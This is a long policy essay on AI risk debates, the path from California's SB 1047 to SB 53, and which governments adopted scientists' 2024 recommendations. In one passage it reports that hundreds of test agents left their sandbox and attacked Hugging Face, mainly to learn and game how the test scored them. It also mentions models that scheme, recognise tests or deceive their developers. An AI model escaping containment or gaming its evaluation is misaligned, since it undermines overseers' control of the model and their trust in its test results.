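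Bengio and colleagues replied in their policy article that society has to address both present and future risks, because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Their recommendations partly support this. A third of research budgets would go to safety and ethical use together, and outside audits can find bias as well as hacking ability. The "Stochastic Parrots" group also wanted companies to document their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce, which is close to asking developers to carry the burden of proof.

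Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than their concern about catastrophe.

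This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. But journals have limited pages and parliamentary committees have limited hearings, so time spent on loss of control leaves less for bias, however worried committee members are about it. The experiments didn't study editors or legislators. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of weeks of coverage, as in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future.

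### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to basing policy on estimates of existential risk in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard a figure such as 10 percent as a personal judgement, even though it looks like a measurement.

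Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed an alternative approach to AI policy in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it works. They therefore recommend focusing on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, and on gathering better evidence. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would make society more fragile.

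The existing estimates differ enough to support their complaint. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3 percent. The figure in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, though that question had no deadline and included disempowerment. People who have worked at the leading companies also disagree. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

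Such differences can decide whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.1 percent as much as the catastrophe. It is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 percent, which it is on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If the rule cost a tenth as much, it would be worthwhile on both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies of this kind, which would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

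Estimates for less extreme disasters have similar problems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. The 272 participants, who specialise in assessing AI risk, thought 18 of 24 risk categories had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they put the number at five.

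In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, so a severe financial crash would count. The researchers warned readers not to combine the figures. Treating 18 risks of 10 percent as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the categories overlap, and one cyberattack could count under several of them.

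Supporters of strict rules can reasonably reply that some rules don't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. The capability milestones that Bengio and colleagues propose require people to agree only that a model able to do certain things would be dangerous. The milestones are also easier to test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The claim that AI will probably kill everyone is very hard to check in advance, but a tester can at least show that a model has a particular ability.

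Milestones shift the disagreement to a more manageable question but don't end it, partly because researchers also dispute how much tests can show. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that a model could get from a virus's design to a working weapon, because the temperature, order and timing of each step have to be right. A milestone based on written answers about viruses might therefore trigger strict rules much too early. People may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, some forecasters took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others expected such voluntary restraint to replace government action.

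Events since 2023 have supported the claim that such estimates are unreliable, but have also weakened the case for waiting. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By September 2026, AI systems were already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This happened much earlier than the researchers had estimated, and errors in that direction leave governments less time to prepare.

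### Were the recent incidents just engineering failures?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has rejected most of their warnings. He didn't sign the October 2026 letter on AI systems that can hack, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and don't point to an existential risk. LeCun is a professor at New York University. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models, though some news reports on the letter still described him as a Meta scientist. His new company gives him an interest in the claim that large language models are a dead end, but he made that claim long before he founded it.

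LeCun is right that better engineering would have prevented much of the harm. A test environment with no route to the internet would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do.

But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they left, since an ordinary program would have stayed in the test environment. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it. Nobody had told them to do this.

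The motive also counts against the most alarming interpretation, because cheating on a test is very different from wanting to harm people. The incident is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence about whether they would do so to seize power.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for the letter's main requests. If the incidents were engineering failures, containment standards and incident reports are the obvious remedies, as in other industries where engineering failures can hurt people. The BCS letter's signatories held both positions, denying that AI was an existential threat but wanting professional standards, international cooperation and strong regulation. LeCun's objection is much more damaging to a proposal such as a ban on superintelligence, which makes little sense if better containment would solve the problem.

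The events of 2026 have weakened the objection in one respect. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably call the escape of AI systems from their developers' control speculation. It has now happened several times on a small scale, so the debate is now about what these escapes mean rather than whether they can happen.

### Do technical researchers define safety too narrowly?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former acting head of the White House's science office, argued in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, July 2023) that a technology's safety in practice depends on its design and also on the organisations, workers and institutions around it. On this view, a model that passes every technical test can still be unsafe if a company uses it for the wrong job or nobody has the power to object. They also argued that technologists shouldn't decide on their own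 which harms count.

Bengio and colleagues included legal scholars, and they made proposals on liability and whistleblowers. But most of the group were computer scientists, and they said little about how people affected by a system would help decide what "safe" means.

There is some evidence that women and men in the field have different concerns about AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8 percent of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 percent of men, and women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Men made up 81 percent of the respondents, so a safety agenda based on the field's average opinion would mostly reflect men's priorities.

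The same survey suggests that the technical researchers don't see safety as only a matter of better code. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

The Delphi study supports Lazar and Nelson more directly. Its participants included competitive dynamics (the pressure on companies and countries to outrun each other) and the centralisation of power among the five most likely sources of severe harm. Better alignment research wouldn't remove either, and a perfectly obedient AI system could make the centralisation of power worse. The participants came from 37 countries and from industry, academia, government and civil society, a broader range of backgrounds than a typical paper's authors have.

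The break-in at Hugging Face also fits this view better than it fits either side of the argument with LeCun. It happened because the agents were willing to cheat and because a company had tested them in an environment they could leave. If only one of these problems were fixed, the next company would depend entirely on that fix. Events since 2023 have probably strengthened this objection more than the other four. It is also the easiest for the signatories to accept, because they would mostly have to add to their proposals.

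### Too weak, or too expensive?

Some critics share the signatories' fears but think the proposed measures are far too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the pause letter in March 2023 because, he wrote in *TIME*, it understated the danger. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Nate Soares, who now leads the institute, considers human extinction the most likely outcome of building superintelligence. He objected to the soft wording of *Pacing the Frontier* for much the same reason.

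In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving told Reuters that this wasn't enough. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that one of them could stop without the others.

Irving's argument for stopping alone is strongest when the company has a clear lead. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for up to six months without losing the lead, and could use that time for safety research. If three companies are level, stopping one of them would not delay the frontier, though it might still put pressure on the other two.

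Other critics worry about the harm from doing too much. BCS called the pause proposed in 2023 unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, assessed *Pacing the Frontier* in more detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They agree that evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly.

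Even so, they want governments to prepare. One unusual reason is that they expect a political backlash to produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, if AI causes serious disruption and nobody has a plan. Someone who cares mainly about keeping AI progress fast could support preparation for this reason alone.

Their version of pacing has two steps. The government would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It would then give any company that passed that point incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Research would change direction without necessarily stopping. This would cost much less than a halt, but it would leave a company free to continue some of the work that worries Soares.

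Fist and colleagues also set five conditions for any policy in the meantime:

- It applies only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It is cheap, or clearly useful, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive.
- It doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
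- It doesn't create a regulator that others could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third condition is close to the advice of Narayanan and Kapoor, although the two groups expect AI to develop at quite different speeds. The 23 recommendations that meet all five conditions include more transparency, better technology for verifying international agreements and stronger defences against disruption. Several of the 23 also appear in the *Science* articles. Fist and colleagues would not force companies to publish the science behind their progress, and would require disclosure mainly about how companies manage risk.

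A halt would probably fail the second and third conditions, since it would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small. Soares could reply that the conditions assume there will be time to do more later. The two camps disagree mainly about that assumption, and better estimates of cost wouldn't settle it. Starting with cheap measures makes sense if a severe warning is likely to come before a disaster, but if the disaster is itself the first clear warning, they may only create the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

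Events since 2023 offer some support for each side. According to The Decoder, the pause letter did not change the industry's pace. This supports the view that polite requests achieve little, though a demand for a permanent halt might have achieved no more. The incidents of 2026 were the kind of limited warning that gradual policies rely on. They did modest damage, became public within weeks, and prompted hundreds of scientists to ask for specific changes.

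## How experts shaped California's AI law

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on which prominent AI experts had taken opposite sides. He vetoed it, commissioned a report from a group that included one of the bill's leading critics, and signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The bills, the main letters and the report are all public, so readers can check which parts of the law the experts influenced.

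### Four tests of influence

A law can resemble a recommendation without owing anything to it. Four tests help to tell the difference:

1. The experts made the recommendation before legislators wrote the provision.
2. The texts match, either word for word or in details that legislators could easily have settled differently.
3. Officials credit the experts.
4. Other causes don't explain the provision as well.

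The first test can rule out influence but can't establish it. The third is easy to pass because politicians like to say that scientists support their bills. The fourth is the hardest because it depends on what legislators would have done without the advice. Suppose a senator has already decided to protect whistleblowers, waits for a report that recommends it, and copies a sentence from the report into his bill. The bill would pass the first three tests even though the report hadn't affected his decision.

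### The letters for and against SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, as TIME reported. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, with outside auditors checking their work. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarizes these provisions.

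Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill in *'The Godmother of AI'* (Li, 2024), published in Fortune on 6 August 2024. She objected that developers would be liable for misuse they couldn't predict. She also thought that programmers would be reluctant to build on open models that somebody could switch off, and that students and academics, who depend on those models, would suffer most. She called the bill's size threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. But she supported legislation in principle and offered to help Wiener write a better bill. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing lab at Berkeley, also criticised the bill, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

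The next day Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses in support of the bill. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, required no licence, and let companies assess their own risks. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had asked for much more in *Science* that May, including powers to license exceptionally capable systems. The fourth signatory, Lawrence Lessig, teaches law at Harvard.

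Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step". Much of their disagreement was about what the bill would do, a question lawyers could have helped to settle. For example, the version that reached Newsom required a shutdown ability only for models a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That seems to have excluded copies other people had downloaded, which were Li's main concern.

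Politicians on each side cited the experts who agreed with them. Senator Scott Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Eight members of Congress urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with Li, as Fortune (2024) reported. Lovely noted in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the politicians had mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI company, which had backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both sides had famous scientists, so an official would have learned very little by judging the bill on its supporters' and opponents' reputations.

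Hinton also joined employees of AI companies in signing a September statement that said testing for severe harms was feasible, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Opponents of the bill included OpenAI and a coalition whose *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (NetChoice, 2024) objected to regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

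### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He had three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
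- It lacked what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their capabilities were heading.

Li published her article almost eight weeks before the veto, so it could have influenced Newsom. However, his stated reasons only partly matched hers. Both disliked the threshold, but she worried that it would eventually cover universities, while he worried that it would miss dangerous small models. His veto message doesn't mention her, open models or shutdown switches. Companies and members of Congress were also pressing for a veto, so her article may have made little difference. Newsom clearly respected her judgement, though, because he asked her to help lead a group of expert advisers.

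### How the experts wrote their report

Newsom's other two choices were Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Eight of their working group's 23 authors also wrote the July 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based policy, based on the author list in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025).

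The group released a draft on 18 March 2025. The draft's 24 named reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who were on one side of the 2024 dispute, and Stoica, who was on the other. Anyone could comment through an online form until 8 April, and more than 60 people and organisations did. Universities, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June, with a summary of the criticisms and changes. Some commenters thought a comparison with tobacco companies gave AI companies too little credit for voluntary safety measures. Others disagreed about whether computing power was a useful threshold. The final version added new evidence that models can scheme and recognise tests, discussed protection for whistleblowers who aren't employees, and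 strengthened the warning against relying on computing power alone.

This process was more open than journal peer review, which usually hides the reviewers' objections from readers. But the group promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so outsiders can't tell whether a company or a professor prompted a particular change.

The authors summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They made four main recommendations:

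- Transparency. Developers should publish more about their data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use their models. An index of 14 major developers had given them an average score of only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects.
- Outside testing. Independent testers are more numerous and varied than company staff, and have less reason to please the company. The authors wanted legal protection for them, along with a way to pass on their findings, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.
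- Whistleblowers. Protection could cover more than reports of lawbreaking, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. It could also extend to contractors, although that would cost companies more.
- Incident reporting. Developers should have to report harmful events, while users should be able to. The state should start with a narrow definition so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, then revise it as it learns.

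The California Report on Frontier AI Policy took no position on any bill. That probably made it easier for people who had fought over SB 1047 to work on the report together, but it left legislators to decide which principles to turn into legal duties.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 while "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press. At first, the bill's only main parts were whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

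In July, three weeks after the final report, he amended the bill to require safety disclosures and incident reporting. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the changes would "codify recommendations" of the working group. An Assembly committee then proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030 and credited the report.

By September, legislators had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They made these changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

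The table compares the two bills with the report. The final text of the law comes from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write a plan before training and send it to the Attorney General | Publish more about safety and security | Publish a plan, follow it and review it yearly |
| Outside testing | Outside audits | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose the role of outside testers; no audits or legal protection |
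| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report safety concerns | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Protect employees who manage serious safety risks; includes dangers that break no law |
| Incidents | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers must report; users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; the public may report |
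| Threshold | Models costing over $100 million to train | Fit the threshold to the goal; don't use computing power alone | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; safety plans only from companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No recommendation | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | No ban |
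| Enforcement | Liability for harm and imminent threats | No recommendation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Design a public computing cluster, if the state provides funding | No recommendation | Same as SB 1047 |

### Applying the tests

Officials credited the group's report. In the signing announcement from the California Governor's Office (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. Legislators named the group in the law's opening findings and copied some of its principles almost word for word.

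The experts' report listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key ways to increase transparency. The law copies that sentence but omits "third-party evaluations". The drafters evidently worked from the report and used the parts they could get passed. Findings impose no duties, so copied findings are weaker evidence of influence than copied rules.

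The provisions themselves give a more mixed result:

| Provision in SB 53 | Did the report come first? | Do the texts match? | Did officials credit the report? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Before SB 53's version, but after SB 1047 | Broadly | Yes | SB 1047; companies' existing plans |
| Disclosure of outside testing | Before SB 53's version, but after SB 1047 | Weakly | Yes, especially for the audits later cut | Industry opposition |
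| Whistleblower protection | No | Partly | Yes | Wiener's earlier proposals |
| Incident reporting | Before SB 53's version, but after SB 1047 | Fairly closely | Yes | SB 1047; industry pressure for a narrow definition |
| Yearly review of thresholds | Yes | Very closely | Only in general terms | Few obvious ones |

Wiener put whistleblower protection in SB 53 in February, before the group had released even a draft of its report. The report therefore can't be the reason he proposed the provision, though it may have helped him defend it.

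The best evidence of influence is in a minor provision, the yearly review. The working group had suggested judging a threshold by how early a company can tell that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three things in the same order, and it uses the report's phrase "external verifiability", so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

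Legislators largely ignored the report's advice when they set the threshold. The experts had cautioned against generic measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model, but legislators used revenue to decide who must publish a safety plan. They also used computing power to define a frontier model, and that cutoff may already be too high. If Kaplan's figures measure computing power the same way the law does, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it.

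The experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, and industry wanted one too, so both may have influenced the final law. It limits several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause death or injury. A developer whose models broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not have to report it, unless the models had also deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

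### Other explanations for the law

Wiener's own aims explain much of SB 53. He had been trying to regulate frontier AI since early 2024, and the law includes CalCompute, which the experts never recommended. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted how closely the group's draft principles echoed the vetoed SB 1047. That bill may therefore have partly influenced the report. The report discussed SB 1047, and several of its reviewers had campaigned for or against it.

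Advocacy groups had also worked on the issue for years. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener and three organisations, including the group itself. Like everyone else involved, the group had a reason to claim credit.

Industry lobbying best explains what is missing from the law. The experts didn't address shutdowns or liability, which could explain why the law has no provisions on them. But that doesn't explain why audits and contractors were removed, since those changes moved the bill away from the experts' report. Trade groups were still opposing the bill or demanding amendments that September, although Anthropic supported it. The remaining penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer that must publish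 a safety plan.

Adam Billen, a representative of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the final amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and others, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. He also said the amendments brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. That was true of the new disclosures for smaller developers, but hardly of the bill as a whole.

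The report may have mattered more for Newsom's signature than for the bill's text. Legislators had already passed a much stricter bill in 2024, so they didn't need experts to persuade them to regulate. Newsom had demanded evidence, and the report, which bore the name of a scientist who had opposed the 2024 bill, supplied some. His office introduced her as the "godmother of AI" in its June release (California Governor's Office, 2025). In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he said the law would provide oversight of the "use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI, a phrase that also appears in the report's summary.

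But SB 53 doesn't meet Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, which was that it focused on the largest models. SB 53 does too, and it exempts companies with less revenue from the main duties. The public documents don't show whether the evidence changed his mind about small models or whether that objection had mattered less to him than the strength of the opposition.

### Commissioned advice and outside letters

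The case suggests that commissioned advice has some advantages over letters. In 2024 Newsom had to choose between two groups of famous scientists who were writing about an existing bill. In 2025 he had one report, which experts from both groups had been able to criticise in draft. It also arrived while Wiener was still writing his bill, so legislators could use its details. And because Newsom had asked for the report, it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill that appeared to follow it.

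But an official who commissions advice also chooses the advisers and the question, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence that they changed his mind. The working group left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres because it understood its task to be advising on frontier models. General principles also let politicians claim to follow the advice while dropping its demanding parts, as happened with outside testing. The professors who wrote in 2024 had no such restrictions, so they could endorse a particular bill, and anyone could see afterwards that Newsom had rejected their request.

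The letters may also have helped prompt the working group's later report. Experts on both sides made SB 1047 a national controversy, which helped create the political problem the group was supposed to solve. Newsom might never have commissioned a report without that dispute.

One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the commissioned report from that of the letters, because too much else changed between the two bills. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, its sponsors had negotiated it with the governor's staff, and AI had become more capable. Newsom might have signed a bill this mild in 2024 with only the letters to guide him, or vetoed a second SB 1047 even if his own experts had recommended all of it. A fair comparison would need to apply the same tests to many commissioned reports and many letters, including reports that governments shelved.

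## Which recommendations governments adopted

SB 53 applies only in California. The 2024 *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommends many separate measures, so it can serve as a checklist for comparing what national governments have done. By late 2026 the European Union had written three of the eight main measures into law. The US federal government, the UK and China had not fully adopted any, but each had partly adopted some, sometimes for reasons the article doesn't mention.

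### The 2024 checklist in late 2026

In the table below, "adopted" means a binding rule covers most of the recommendation. "Partial" means a binding rule covers only part of it or serves another purpose. "Voluntary" means a government has backed a promise that companies can break without a legal penalty. Some entries were hard to classify.

Most of them come from five texts:

- **The AI Act** (EU, 2024) puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk.
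- **The code of practice for general-purpose AI** (EU, July 2025) explains how to meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign it, but they still have to obey the Act.
- **The Frontier AI Safety Commitments** are promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.
- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026.
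- **The Interim Measures** (China, 2023) regulate generative AI services that companies offer to the public.

| Item | EU | US (federal) | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Adopted: AI Act, Art. 55 | Absent: the 2022 cyber-incident act covers critical infrastructure, not AI models | Absent: the NIS Regulations 2018 cover some digital services, not AI models | Partial: 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
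| Whistleblower protection | Adopted: AI Act, Art. 87; Directive 2019/1937 | Absent: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) is only a bill | Partial: Employment Rights Act 1996, s. 43B | Absent: Interim Measures, Art. 18, only lets users complain |
| Registration | Adopted: AI Act, Arts. 52 and 53 | Absent: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Absent: the 2024 King's Speech promised rules, but no act has followed | Partial: Interim Measures, Art. 17 |
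| Outside auditors | Partial: AI Act, Art. 92; code of practice | Voluntary: White House Accord | Voluntary: Bletchley statement on safety testing (2023) | Partial: Interim Measures, Art. 19 (state inspection) |
| Safety cases | Partial: AI Act, Art. 55; code, Commitment 7 | Absent: the accord asks for controls and audits only | Absent: a government institute studies them, but no law requires them | Partial: Interim Measures, Art. 17 |
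| Licensing | Absent: Art. 93 allows a recall, but only after release | Partial: Export Administration Regulations | Absent: the 2023 white paper on AI regulation relied on existing regulators | Partial: Interim Measures, Art. 17 |
| If-then commitments | Voluntary: code, Commitment 4 | Voluntary: Seoul commitments | Voluntary: Seoul commitments | Voluntary: Seoul commitments (Zhipu AI) |
| One third of budgets | Absent from the AI Act | Absent from the accord | Absent from the white paper | Absent from the Interim Measures |

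The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in 2025 have extra time to comply, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026).

The EU's versions are also narrower than the article's. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to monitor the use of supercomputers, while the Act only makes a developer notify the Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The Act's whistleblower rule protects people who report breaches of the Act, which leaves out dangers that break no rule. The EU also shelved its plan for AI liability rules, another of the article's requests, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

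In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which did not require a vote in Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The federal government has no incident reporting rules of its own, and California's could therefore face a federal challenge.

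The US government has held back particular models, however. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the administration was doing this with few rules and little transparency. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the administration's framework for AI was still secret in October. These interventions resemble licensing, but a developer can't look up the standard its model has to meet.

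Officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, have been informally reporting to a White House office at that office's request, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This raises doubts about whether a politically inconvenient test result would reach the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release because companies agree to let it, but until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving it early access. Despite its law, the EU had a similar problem and waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export control orders.

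China's entries are the hardest to classify. Before a company launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must assess the chatbot's security and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, and in practice it needs their approval. The assessment mainly covers what the chatbot says, including about politics, although the process resembles registration, a safety case and a licence combined. The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, though Bengio and colleagues thought oversight should start there.

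### How scientists' texts reach officials

Scientists can advise officials directly. Bengio testified to a US Senate committee in the summer of 2023, and in August he summarised his advice for a federal advisory committee. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) recommended adaptable national rules, an international agreement, more public money for open safety research, and classified research on defences against rogue AI. Bengio thought the US should start by talking to China.

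Written advice like this can be much more detailed than a short statement. Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories that would do the classified work, mostly with government funding, and suggested which countries might join. But a committee does not have to answer such advice.

Summits give officials a deadline, which helps scientists who have a proposal ready. At the Seoul summit, the 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The *Science* article had recommended if-then commitments like these, but it came out only the day before the summit. Anthropic had published commitments of this kind in September 2023, a month before the article's first version, so companies and scientists were developing the idea at the same time.

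Leaders also quote scientists. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, then called for a "global panel" of scientists, companies and independent experts like the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). She used the scientists' authority to support her own proposal, which their sentence did not include. A short statement is especially easy to use in this way because it names no action.

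In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that leading companies' chief executives were saying it was time "to pace the frontier". The phrase is nearly the title of the employees' statement from that July, though she credited the executives. She offered to host talks with the companies, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), and promised to work with Canada, the UK and others on testing models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She didn't announce a new limit on AI development.

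Scientists influence policy most directly when governments let them write the rules. The AI Act left many details to the code of practice, and the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani, lead author on the 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based policy, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

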